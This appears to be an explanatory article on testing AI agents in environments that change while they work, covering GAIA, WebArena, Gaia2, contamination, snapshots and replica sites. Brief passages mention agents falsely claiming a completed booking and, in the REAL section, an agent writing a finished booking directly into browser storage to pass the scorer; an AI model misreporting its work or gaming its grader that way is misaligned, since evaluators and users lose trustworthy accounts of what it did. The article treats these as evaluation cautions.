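# Evaluating AI assistants in environments that change while they work

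## What dynamic and asynchronous tests are

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly taking actions and reading their results. People use agents as assistants that search the web, answer email, fill in forms and keep calendars. Testers measure how well agents do this work using benchmarks, which are collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether the agent succeeded. In most benchmarks, the environment, such as an inbox or web page, stays as the tester left it until the agent acts on it. Dynamic tests include changes that the agent did not cause, and asynchronous tests let time pass while the agent is still working out what to do.

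### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. Someone who asks it to arrange a meeting gets a list of steps and has to carry them out by hand, a pattern that Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes as the user becoming the model's hands. An agent carries out the steps itself, by going round the following loop:

1. **Observe.** A program around the model, the scaffold, passes it the user's request, the record of the run so far and the current state of things, for example a screenshot of a web page.
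2. **Choose an action.** The model usually writes some reasoning and then names an action, such as searching the inbox for an invoice.
3. **Call a tool.** A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching email or booking a cab. The model only writes the request. The scaffold runs it.
4. **Read the result.** The scaffold adds the tool's output, or its error message, to the record, and the loop starts again. It ends when the model gives a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit.

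Scaffolds differ in ways that affect scores. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an early test on live websites, let its agent see only its three most recent views of the page and stopped it after 15 steps. Many developers say "harness" instead of "scaffold", and some use the two words for different layers of the same program. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) says the terms have no agreed definitions yet. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold together. Results in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) give an idea of how large the scaffold's effect is. On GAIA, a set of research questions from 2023, OpenAI's o4-mini model scored 58.2% on its low reasoning setting in one scaffold and 55.8% on its high setting in another.

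The trajectory is the full record of a run. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. For example, an agent can end a run by saying it has booked a flight even though the airline's database holds no reservation.

The agent often gets its tools through an MCP server, a program that offers tools in a common format, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), distinguishes the host (the application the user runs), the client (a connector inside that application) and the server that supplies the tools. The revision of 28 July 2026, announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), dropped the opening handshake and the sessions that earlier versions relied on, so anyone who tests agents through MCP should note which revision the servers follow.

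### Change and time are separate properties

An environment is the set of apps, pages and data an agent acts on. It is dynamic if things in it change for reasons other than the agent's actions. It is asynchronous if its clock runs while the agent thinks, and synchronous if the clock is paused until the agent acts. People often confuse the two properties because they nearly always occur together outside tests, but everyday life has rough examples of each combination.

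| | Time does not run while you think | Time runs while you think |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing changes by itself** | A jigsaw puzzle left on a table | A written exam: the paper stays the same, the minutes go by |
| **Other things change too** | A card game played in turns: nobody moves until you have, and then the others do as they like | Changing trains at a station where the platforms are being switched |

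Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, works like the card game. The business is dynamic because customers buy things without asking the agent. But according to *ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025), time moves forward only when the agent acts, and the simulation delivers new events in a batch each simulated morning, so the agent can think about its prices for as long as it likes without losing anything.

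*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares a synchronous loop with a real-time one. In the synchronous loop, the environment stays in state *s* until the model produces an action *a*, however long that takes, and then moves to its next state, *T*(*s*, *a*). In the real-time loop, the environment updates every interval Δ, whether or not the model has finished. If an action is ready, the next state is *T*(*s*, *a*). Otherwise it is *T*(*s*, null), where null means that the agent did nothing.

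With a large enough Δ, the real-time loop becomes the synchronous one. So asynchrony is partly a matter of degree, and it depends on the agent as well as the environment. For example, an inbox that receives one message an hour is hardly an asynchronous test for an agent that answers in ten seconds.

Schneider and colleagues measured Δ in tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces one at a time, and so did Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. Seconds would have been the obvious unit, but then a faster computer would change the score. The effect of the clock alone can be very large. In the arcade games Frogger and Snake, a small model trained on versions that stopped and waited lost at least 97% of its reward when Schneider and colleagues cut the interval from 400 tokens to 50. The rules of the games were the same throughout. (These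 are games with a small model, so the figure says little about how much an office assistant would lose.)

The literature uses "dynamic" and "asynchronous" inconsistently. The standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines a dynamic environment as one that changes while the agent deliberates, according to lecture slides from Simon Fraser University that reproduce the definition. That is much closer to "asynchronous" as defined above, and both Wen and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues use "dynamic" in this sense. Slides from the National University of Singapore (2004) add the term "semidynamic" for the exam case, where nothing changes except the score. A benchmark described as dynamic may therefore have either property or both, so readers need to check whether the clock stops while the model generates text.

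### A short history of the benchmarks

Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT released *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues) in November 2023. It contains 466 questions that are tedious for people but not difficult, each with one short correct answer. One asks for the enrolment in a particular clinical trial on acne, as listed on a US government website (the answer is 90). Agents only had to read and click, because the team did not want to spam real websites by having them post comments, upload files or book meetings.

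GAIA's questions were fixed, but the web kept changing. A Wikipedia article might lose the needed fact before an agent tried to answer the question, so Mialon and colleagues often put a date or version into the question and preferred sources likely to last. They judged that this worked well enough in practice. Still, they expected GAIA to decay, either because its answers would leak into training data or because pages would vanish, and they wrote that "static benchmarks are broken benchmarks in the making". GPT-4's plugins (add-on tools) also changed or disappeared from the store so often that the team called its GPT-4 score an estimate of the model's potential rather than an easily reproducible result. Live search still adds noise to GAIA, which is partly why *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats success on repeated attempts at the same question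 as a matter of chance.

WebVoyager, published in January 2024, set 643 tasks on 15 popular live websites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights. Hongliang He and colleagues expected pop-ups, floating ads and constant updates, and wanted them in the test because they thought a useful agent has to cope with them. But only 22.3% of the tasks had a reference answer that the team considered complete and stable in the short term. The others were open-ended, had too many correct answers to list, or asked for information that changes, such as ticket prices.

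Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already avoided live sites in *WebArena*, because changing content, altered configurations and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep out automated visitors) make it hard to compare agents fairly over time. They built and hosted their own shop, discussion forum, code-sharing site and content management system, filled them with data sampled from real ones, and wrote 812 tasks. The sites are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and a script resets them to the same starting point. Agents could safely place orders and delete reviews, and testers could check the database to see whether they had, but the sites change only when the agent acts.

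The first scores on all three benchmarks are out of date. GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% of GAIA's questions correctly, compared with 92% for people, and the best WebArena agent of 2023 completed 14.41% of its tasks. By 2025, the best result listed in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* for GAIA's public questions was 64.8%, and Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025) called GAIA's easiest levels too easy.

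That post announced GAIA's successor, Gaia2, which Meta released in September 2025 together with the platform it runs on, Agents Research Environments (ARE). Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Gaia2* at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Gaia2 combines a controlled environment, as in WebArena, with events the agent did not cause and a clock that keeps running while the model generates text.

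### What Gaia2 contains

Gaia2 takes place on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, chats, contacts, a calendar, shopping and cabs. The apps give the agent 101 tools. The phone has ten versions, called universes, each filled with the messages, contacts and appointments of one invented person, such as a retired French physics professor.

Each test is a scenario, which consists of a task, its starting state, scheduled events and a check for success. People wrote 800 scenarios, 160 for each of five abilities. The team then made two altered versions of each scenario in a sample of 160, which added 320 more. The total is 1,120, though Hugging Face rounded this to 1,000 at the launch. Results are reported in seven groups, called splits.

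| Split | What the agent has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make a long series of changes in the right order | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger |
| Search | Piece together an answer from several apps | Find the city where most of the user's friends live |
| Ambiguity | Notice an impossible or unclear request and ask | Book yoga at 6 pm for six days, and ask if anything clashes |
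| Adaptability | Change the plan when its earlier actions have consequences | Rebook a property viewing if a friend suggests another time |
| Time | Act at the right moment | Order a cab if colleagues have not replied after three minutes |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents that control the apps | The search for the friends' city, without direct access to contacts or chats |
| Noise | Finish despite tool errors and irrelevant events | The property viewing, with random tool failures and stray messages |

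Agent2Agent and Noise are the two altered sets. The clock runs in every split, but it pauses between turns, when the agent has reported back and the simulation is waiting for the user. Some splits have more change than others. In Adaptability, new events follow from something the agent did. For example, the friend writes back because the agent wrote to her. These events are dynamic only in that the agent does not control what the reply says. Noise has the clearest examples of events that have nothing to do with the agent.

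The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven splits, so Search counts as much as Time. A single figure, such as the 42% that GPT-5 reached in the 2025 tests, therefore does not show how well an agent copes with change.

### Why realism, repeatability and a trustworthy score conflict

Testers want a test that resembles real work, gives the same results when someone else runs it, and counts a run as a success only if the assistant succeeded. It is hard to achieve all three at once.

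Real websites make the most realistic tests, but nobody can reset them. If an agent books the last room in a hotel, the next agent faces a different task. Copying the site solves this, but Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe problems with each kind of copy in *WebAnything*. Copies made with human help need engineering work for every site, generated copies can drift from the original, and recordings can only play back what somebody captured. Their system copies sites automatically. In a blind comparison on 14 page states, human judges found that its copies looked more like the original than human-assisted ones in 12 cases and tied in the other two. But its copies supported only 75% of the functions tested, compared with 80% for the human-assisted ones.

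Realistic tasks are also harder to score, because natural requests tend to have many acceptable answers and someone has to judge them. He and colleagues used GPT-4V, a model that reads images, as an automatic judge and found that it agreed with people 85.3% of the time, which leaves a lot of room for error when two agents are a few points apart. The alternative is to write tasks that have only one right answer. Mialon and colleagues did this and admitted that some of their questions sound unnatural because of the details needed to rule out other answers. Gaia2 has a similar weakness. Its verifier, which decides whether a run succeeded, expects one particular set of changes, so an agent that sends a message through the Messages app fails if the reference solution used Chats. Strict scoring can also reject a good solution. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model failed a task after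 finding a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

Even repeatability and a trustworthy score conflict. A test that never changes is the easiest to repeat, but its answers can leak into training data over the years, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen them. Mialon and colleagues suggested removing GAIA's broken questions and adding new ones every year. That would keep the questions sound, but scores from different years would no longer be directly comparable.

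## What fixed question sets miss

A static question set, such as GAIA, is a fixed list of tasks with fixed reference answers. Several research teams now argue that a good score on such a set makes an agent look more capable than it will be in a real inbox. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) concludes most plainly that testers should move from static datasets to simulated environments. The argument rests on several separate mechanisms that differ a lot in size and in the quality of the evidence for them, and one of them makes agents look worse than they are.

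### What the tasks leave out

Most question sets, including GAIA, test how well an agent reads information, and its answers change nothing in the world. An assistant also has to change things, such as by sending emails, moving appointments and ordering cabs. Mistakes in these actions last. For example, an assistant can't unsend an email by sending another.

An assistant's skill at finding information does not guarantee skill at making changes. In Gaia2, a Search task needs only one write action, the final answer to the user, while an Execution task needs several. xAI's Grok-4 scored 57.5% on Search, almost the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 8.8% on Execution, where Gemini scored 39.2%. Froger and colleagues often got empty responses from xAI's servers, so a technical problem may explain part of that gap. Fixed task lists can require changes, as WebArena's orders and deletions show,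 but sets of questions with one short answer each generally don't.

In most benchmarks, the environment also changes only when the agent acts. In their ICLR talk, Froger and colleagues gave GAIA, SWE-bench (fixing bugs in real software projects), Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and AppWorld (simulated apps) as examples. In these tests, an agent that takes ten minutes on a task can score the same as one that takes ten seconds. The tests also cannot show whether an agent would notice that somebody had moved a meeting after the agent read the calendar.

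The tools in fixed question sets also usually work. When Hugging Face launched Gaia2, it complained that pages never fail to load in existing simulations. Tools can fail in sets that run on the live web, and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that unstable tools affect GAIA runs too. But nobody controls when those failures happen, so they make the score noisier without measuring how well the agent recovers.

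### Answers from memory

A language model may already know from its training the answers that a test expects it to look up. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) measured this by testing models without tools on several question sets. One was BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions that are supposed to need long browsing, such as identifying a school from events it held in 2002 and 2003. With four attempts at each question and no search, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% right at least once. With search it got 73.0%, so the tools added only 28.5 points. On GAIA, another of the sets, each of the six models tested answered at least a fifth of the questions without tools.

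The team then removed every document that supported the right answer from a fixed collection and let models search what remained. Their average success rate fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. More than half of the search queries started from something the model had come up with itself, and the researchers concluded that agents often guess first and then search for confirmation. But the collection still held decoys that resembled the right documents, which may explain part of the drop.

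To test searching without this help from memory, the team wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days, leaving out major news. No model reached 2% without tools. With tools, all 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 72.1% to 43.2%. People solved 30% of a sample of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions were probably not harder. The models' ranking also changed, with DeepSeek v3.2 moving from last of the seven open models to second.

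This problem is wider than leaked test questions, because a model can know the facts without having seen the question. It is also hard to fix permanently, because the 335 questions will have the same problem once later models have trained on those 90 days of facts. Anyone who publishes a score on a search benchmark can at least run the same questions with the tools switched off and report both scores.

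### Answers found during the test

An agent with web access can also come across the benchmark's questions online, often with their answers, even when it is only researching the topic. Researchers call this search-time contamination. It happens during the run, so even a model that finished training before the questions existed can benefit from it.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of contamination. In the mildest, search results point to the benchmark. In the next, the agent retrieves the question or the passage it came from, but not the answer. In the most serious, it retrieves the question and answer together. In the paper's tests on six sets of medical questions, only the most serious degree was consistently associated with more correct answers.

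Contamination was common, but its effect on scores was fairly small. On MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the main agent in the study found the answers to almost a quarter of the questions. Yet the largest inflation that Wang and colleagues report is about 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set written by experts. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the agent found a complete answer to only three of the 149. The effect was small partly because strong models would often have been right anyway. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set, MedQA, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

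An audit of one company's agent on GAIA's 165 public questions gives a similar figure. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reports that the agent came across pages derived from the benchmark in seven runs, all of which counted as correct. The agent scored 75.2%, but would have scored about 71% if all seven runs would have failed without those pages. Recall from training therefore looks like the larger of the two problems, although nobody has measured both on the same questions with the same agents.

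Wang and colleagues recommend testing inside a closed collection of pages, publishing the agent's searches so that others can audit them, and restricting access to the answers. However, using a closed collection makes the web search much less realistic.

### Answers that expire

Reference answers can go out of date, which lowers scores and makes a question set look harder than it is. Suppose a question asks for a film's total box-office takings, and the tester wrote down last year's figure. An agent that correctly looks up today's figure will fail, while one that recalls the old figure from its training may pass, so the set rewards the wrong behaviour.

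*LiveBrowseComp* removed candidate questions whose answers might change within the 90-day window, such as those about cumulative box-office revenue, live sports standings and chart rankings. This is sensible for a question set, but it removes the kind of information people ask assistants to check. It also means a low score on an old set is ambiguous until somebody has gone through the failures by hand.

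### Gaia2's scores by split

Gaia2 includes much of what fixed question sets leave out, so its scores are a good place to look for the size of the effect. Froger and colleagues ran every model in the same simple scaffold, a ReAct loop with one tool call per step. They ran each scenario three times and reported pass@1, the share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt. The table shows their September 2025 results for seven of the paper's fourteen configurations. "High" and "low" are GPT-5's reasoning settings.

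| Pass@1, % | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
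| Kimi K2 | 34.2 | 36.0 | 8.3 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| Grok-4 | 8.8 | 57.5 | 9.4 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 17.5 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

GPT-5 (high) did best on Search and Execution, the two splits closest to older benchmarks. It scored about half as high on Adaptability and Noise, and it completed no Time tasks. GPT-4o, a much weaker model, completed 5.8% of them. Claude 4 Sonnet led on Time and Agent2Agent. Its slight lead on Adaptability was within the margin of error.

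How much the ranking changes depends on the split. Across all fourteen configurations, the rank correlation with Search is 0.94 for Noise, 0.80 for Adaptability and 0.12 for Time (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). The Time figure is imprecise because the Time scores are bunched near zero, but the assistant with the highest Search score missed every deadline.

These models are now old, and in June 2026 the newest entry on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* was still from 30 September 2025. In October 2026, Feng and colleagues published results for three newer models on GAIA and four of Gaia2's splits. The figures below are for a plain ReAct scaffold.

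| Success, % | GAIA | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1 | 50.0 | 84.4 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.7 | 37.5 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.6 | 34.4 | 56.3 | 21.9 | 21.9 |

The 2025 pattern still holds, except that Time scores are no longer close to zero. With only 32 tasks per split, each score could easily be ten points off. Two of the three models are "Flash" models, built for speed and low cost, and their speed probably helps them meet deadlines. None of the three is among the strongest models of 2026, so the table doesn't show how well the best current models perform.

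### How much of the gap comes from change

The difference between two splits' scores doesn't isolate the effect of a changing environment, because the five main splits contain different tasks, written to test different things, and some may be harder. For example, nine of the fourteen configurations scored lower on Ambiguity than on Adaptability, even though the Ambiguity scenarios don't depend on anything changing.

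A controlled comparison would run the same task twice, with and without the change. Gaia2 allows this in two places, and both suggest that subtracting one split's score from another's exaggerates the effect of the change. Claude 4 Sonnet without extra thinking scored 32 points lower on Noise than on Search, but adding the default level of noise to one set of scenarios lowered its score by only about 7 points. When Froger and colleagues removed thinking time from the Time scenarios, GPT-5 (high) rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, still far below its Search score.

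There is no such pair for Adaptability. Evaluators could make one by adding a version of the property-viewing request in which the friend confirms the original time. Without that comparison, part of the low score may come from the length of the task. An Adaptability scenario has one stage before the change and another after it, and the agent has to get both right. If each stage were as hard as an average Execution task and the two were independent, GPT-5 (high) would pass about 48% of scenarios (0.692 × 0.692). It passed 40.4%. Under these rough assumptions, most of the gap between Execution and Adaptability would come from having to complete two stages instead of one.

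This makes the size of the effect much less certain than it appears in the tables, but fixed sets are still a poor measure of live work, since real tasks also tend to have several stages.

### Faulty tests and weak scaffolds

A sceptic could also argue that agents fail because the test is broken. Environments with scheduled events have more parts that can break. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapted more than 80 benchmarks to run in one common system. They reviewed four Gaia2 tasks in their version, and in all four the events that the verifier was waiting for never happened, so every agent timed out whatever it did. Across more than 30 benchmarks, their reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. Many of the rejected tasks did not involve changing environments. One coding task, for instance, failed correct programs for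 not using wording that the instructions had never mentioned.

The fault in the Gaia2 tasks came from the adaptation, so it does not count against the original scores, but it shows that an agent can score low without being weak. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) used the original but clarified the agent's instructions, changed the format of its tool calls, added time limits and counted breakdowns of the judging software separately from the agent's failures. These repairs are reasonable, but the resulting scores are no longer comparable with those of 2025.

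Froger and colleagues reply that an average human annotator can solve every task. This is good evidence that the tasks are possible and the instructions clear enough, but weaker evidence that the agents had a fair chance, because the annotators used a graphical interface and the agents worked through the scaffold. To check the scaffold, the team let three models make several tool calls at once. Scores changed by between −6.3 and +3.0 points, and the order of the models stayed the same.

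That check covered one alternative on two splits. Feng and colleagues compared more scaffolds and found large differences. One scaffold, AutoAgents, designs a team of sub-agents before work begins and then keeps to that design. With DeepSeek V4 Flash it scored 67.9% on GAIA, a few points below plain ReAct. On Adaptability it scored zero with all three models, while ReAct completed 22% to 38% of the same tasks. So a scaffold can do reasonably well on a fixed set and fail completely when plans have to change. This supports the sceptic's point that a low Gaia2 score may be due more to the scaffold than to the model. But it is also some of the best evidence for the original argument, because the GAIA score gave almost no sign of the failure.

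### What fixed sets still do well

Fixed sets are cheap to run and simple to check. A program can instantly compare a GAIA answer with the reference. Agent tests with full environments take much more time and money. Shi and colleagues spent over $300,000 on computing to run eight models on 54 benchmarks. Gaia2 is so slow that *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, which used it to follow a model's progress during training, ran its final test only about once every five hours.

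Fixed question sets are stable, except for answers that expire. As Wang and colleagues say, shared public sets let different groups compare their methods and build on one another's results. They also often work for ranking models. Shi and colleagues found that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and that three well-chosen tasks from a benchmark were enough to reproduce its ranking closely (an average correlation of 0.92). Model rankings on Gaia2's Search split, the part of Gaia2 most like a fixed question set, similarly predicted the rankings on Noise.

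Fixed question sets leave little room to tell the leading agents apart once scores get high. By June 2026, the best official GAIA submission had reached 92.36% with a combination of several models, according to the tracker kept by Steel.dev, a company that sells browser services for agents. That is about the human score from 2023.

Low scores on a fixed question set are still useful for ruling agents out. All fourteen configurations in Froger and colleagues' tests did better on Search than on Adaptability, Noise or Time. An agent that cannot find information in an inbox where nothing important changes is therefore unlikely to manage in one where something important does, and a tester can drop it before running the slower test. A high score shows only that the slower test is worth running on that agent.

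## Choosing between live sites, copies and simulations

A tester who needs more than a fixed question set must first decide where the agent will work. The main options are the live web, a snapshot of its pages, a replica of particular sites, a simulated world with scheduled events, and a periodically reissued benchmark. This decision limits all the later ones. For example, if the agent cannot place an order in the environment, no scoring method can show whether it would have placed the right one.

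### The live web

ClawBench, a recent benchmark, gives agents everyday tasks on the live web, where they use the same sites as everybody else. Its first version has 153 tasks on 144 sites, according to *Claw-Eval-Live* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026). A tester can't look into a real shop's database to see whether an order went through, so ClawBench intercepts the agent's final HTTP request, the message a browser sends when somebody submits a form. According to NAIL-Group's *ClawBench Leaderboard*, a program compares the request's address and type with what the task requires, and a language model then judges the request's contents. Only runs that pass both checks count towards the headline score.

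Some products can only run on the live web, because testers have no way to replace their search tools. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 commercial research products, including OpenAI's Deep Research. People had to type each task into the product's interface and often fix the answer's format by hand, so each product got only one attempt per task. The team also left out about a quarter of the tasks, which only make sense if the tester can block a page that gives the answer away. ChatGPT running the o3 model did better than the team's own o3 agent. The sample was small, but the result suggests that testing the model alone can underrate the product.

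Testing on live sites takes little setup, but someone has to keep checking whether new failures come from the agent or from changes to the site. Testers also can't create specific conditions on demand, such as a real hotel running out of rooms. The most serious weakness is that when a score drops between March and June, the cause may be a worse agent or a changed web, and testers can't rerun the test on the March web to find out.

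### A snapshot of pages and search results

A snapshot is a stored copy of web pages from a known date, paired with a search tool. Agents can find and read pages, but they generally can't fill in forms or buy anything.

Bosse and colleagues built a snapshot system called RetroSearch. When an agent sends a query, RetroSearch runs it on live Google search and discards every result for which it has no stored page. A small language model then writes new previews from the stored text, and the agent receives the list in Google's usual format. The page contents are frozen, but Google still determines their order on the day of the test. Bosse and colleagues assumed this has little effect and planned to study it later. The effect could grow as a snapshot ages, since an agent can't find a stored page by searching once Google stops listing it.

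Most of the work of using a snapshot comes before the first run. A program has to run searches that agents might make and save the pages it finds, typically 10,000 to 110,000 per task, depending on the type of task. Every agent fails if the program misses a page with key information, and the task becomes too easy if it misses a misleading one. Bosse and colleagues consider the second error harder to avoid, because a tester can predict the path to the right answer but not the many paths to wrong ones. Snapshots also need replacing from time to time, since newer models' training data will include events after the snapshot date.

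For some questions, the age of a frozen copy is an advantage. FutureSearch, the company behind Deep Research Bench, tests forecasting with 2,386 questions about events whose outcomes are already known. Its agents research them in a frozen collection of pages because they could look up the outcomes on the live web.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) froze the search engine as well as the pages. They gave OpenAI's o3 each of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking and repairing the evidence, leaving 830 questions. To make the search difficult, the team added pages that came up in Google searches for parts of each question, bringing the collection to 100,195 documents. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions when given the supporting documents directly, so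 the collection contains the evidence an agent needs for most of them.

Testers don't have to build their own collection. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) offers free search over two large web collections, ClueWeb22 and FineWeb, although ClueWeb22 requires a licence agreement. Another version of BrowseComp-Plus pairs its questions with a general web collection that wasn't assembled for them. *CORE* (2026) tested agents on that version, whose collection contains 553 million documents.

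### Whether agents rank the same on frozen and live search

Bosse and colleagues ran the same 11 agents on the live web and on RetroSearch. The table shows the agents' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model behind the agent | Live web | RetroSearch |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (no thinking) | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
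| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (no thinking) | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Agents rank in a similar order on the live web and on RetroSearch's frozen pages, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. Much of that comes from the large gap between the top seven agents and the bottom four, which any reasonable test would show. Among the top seven alone, the correlation is about 0.74. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, was fourth on the live web but tied with o3 for first on RetroSearch. Some of this difference is noise, since there were only 89 tasks and two runs of each. Nine of the 11 agents scored lower on the frozen pages, by up to nine points out of 100, so a frozen score is not a good estimate of the live one. The team collected all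 its results within two months, while the snapshot was fresh, and an older snapshot might agree less well with the live web.

BrowseComp-Plus reports a live-web result for only one model, GPT-5, which scored 59.9% with Google's search. On the frozen collection, GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a traditional method that matches words, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer method that compares meanings. A frozen test can therefore be harder or easier than the live web, depending on the search engine used.

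The search engine also changed the ranking. With BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro came fourth of ten models and Claude Sonnet 4 came eighth. With the newer search engine, they swapped places. GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120B took the top three places both times. Anyone comparing models of similar strength on a snapshot should run them with at least two search engines before calling one better.

The size of the collection may matter less, but the evidence is weak. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) enlarged the collection almost a hundredfold, to 9.8 million documents, and concluded that the rankings held. But they tested only two models, and neither got more than about 10% of the questions right in any condition. With BM25, the two models changed places, though the differences were too small to mean much.

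### A deterministic replica

A replica is a working imitation of a site or app that the tester controls, like WebArena's shop and forum. Garg, Caples and colleagues built 11 of them for *REAL*, each modelled on a well-known service, including Omnizon (Amazon), GoMail (Gmail) and UDriver (Uber). Prices, availability, dates and time zones never change, so every agent gets the same task. Many of the 112 tasks require the agent to change data on a site, such as by booking the place where the user last stayed in London and messaging the landlord about it.

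REAL keeps the state of each site in the agent's browser. When the agent finishes, a program compares the state before and after the run, and the agent passes only if every required change was made. If the task asks for information, a language model judges the answer against a list of criteria. A few tasks are impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, and the agent should report this instead of claiming success.

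With a replica, a tester can create events that they could never arrange on the real site. For example, by adding settings to UDriver's web address, a tester can slow down the search for a driver, make it fail, or cause an error during booking. These faults occur in the same way for every agent, so the tester can compare how well different agents recover.

In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 41% of the tasks, the most of any model in Garg and colleagues' standard scaffold. People completed 96%, with three minutes per task. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 41% is mainly useful for comparison with other models of that time.

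The main drawback of copied sites is that testers have to build and store them. WebArena's copy of Wikipedia alone takes up 89 GB, according to *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026). Garg and colleagues host REAL's sites publicly, which saves testers this work but makes them depend on others to keep the sites online and unchanged.

A replica fails as a test when it is easier than the real site, or easier to cheat. REAL has no CAPTCHAs, and the agent is already logged in. Garg and colleagues criticise WebArena for allowing shortcuts that real sites don't offer, but REAL may have one too. It lets agents run any code in the browser, where it also stores the state used for scoring. In principle, an agent could write a finished booking into the browser's storage without using the booking page. Testers who give agents this access should search the trajectories for such edits.

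### A simulated world with scheduled events

REAL's sites change only when the agent acts. A simulated world adds a clock and a schedule of events. In one scenario on Meta's *ARE* platform, the agent asks the user's mother for a password in a chat app, and she replies by email while the agent is still looking for her answer in the chat. Testers can repeat this event for every agent. They can't schedule it on the live web, and a snapshot has no simulated person to send the email.

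Building a simulation takes effort because its developers have to invent a believable life for the user. A contact in the address book has to match the person in the messages, and the calendar has to fit both. ARE's developers generated this content with a language model and had not yet dealt with the more complicated links between apps. They also had to write the events and the checks that depend on them. A mistake in the schedule can make a task impossible, as in the adapted Gaia2 tasks. Agents in Gaia2 also use tools such as "send email" instead of real pages, so a good score doesn't show that an agent could complete a checkout on a real shopping site.

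### A benchmark reissued at intervals

All these environments become outdated because people start asking assistants for different things. A reissued benchmark stays fixed for some months, until its makers publish a new issue with new tasks. Li and colleagues designed Claw-Eval-Live this way. They update the source of demand for each issue but keep it separate from the issue itself, which never changes after publication.

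Their source is ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons ("skills") that give agents new abilities. They build an issue in five stages:

1. **Collect.** Record the 500 most popular skills on a given date.
2. **Group.** Combine skills that serve the same kind of work, such as repairing files or coordinating several apps.
3. **Weight.** Give each family of work a weight equal to its share of the total popularity.
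4. **Write.** Turn the weighted families into tasks with fixed data and a grading program, and try them out on several pilot models.
5. **Select.** Choose the public tasks from those that worked. For the first issue, in April 2026, the team chose 105 of 157.

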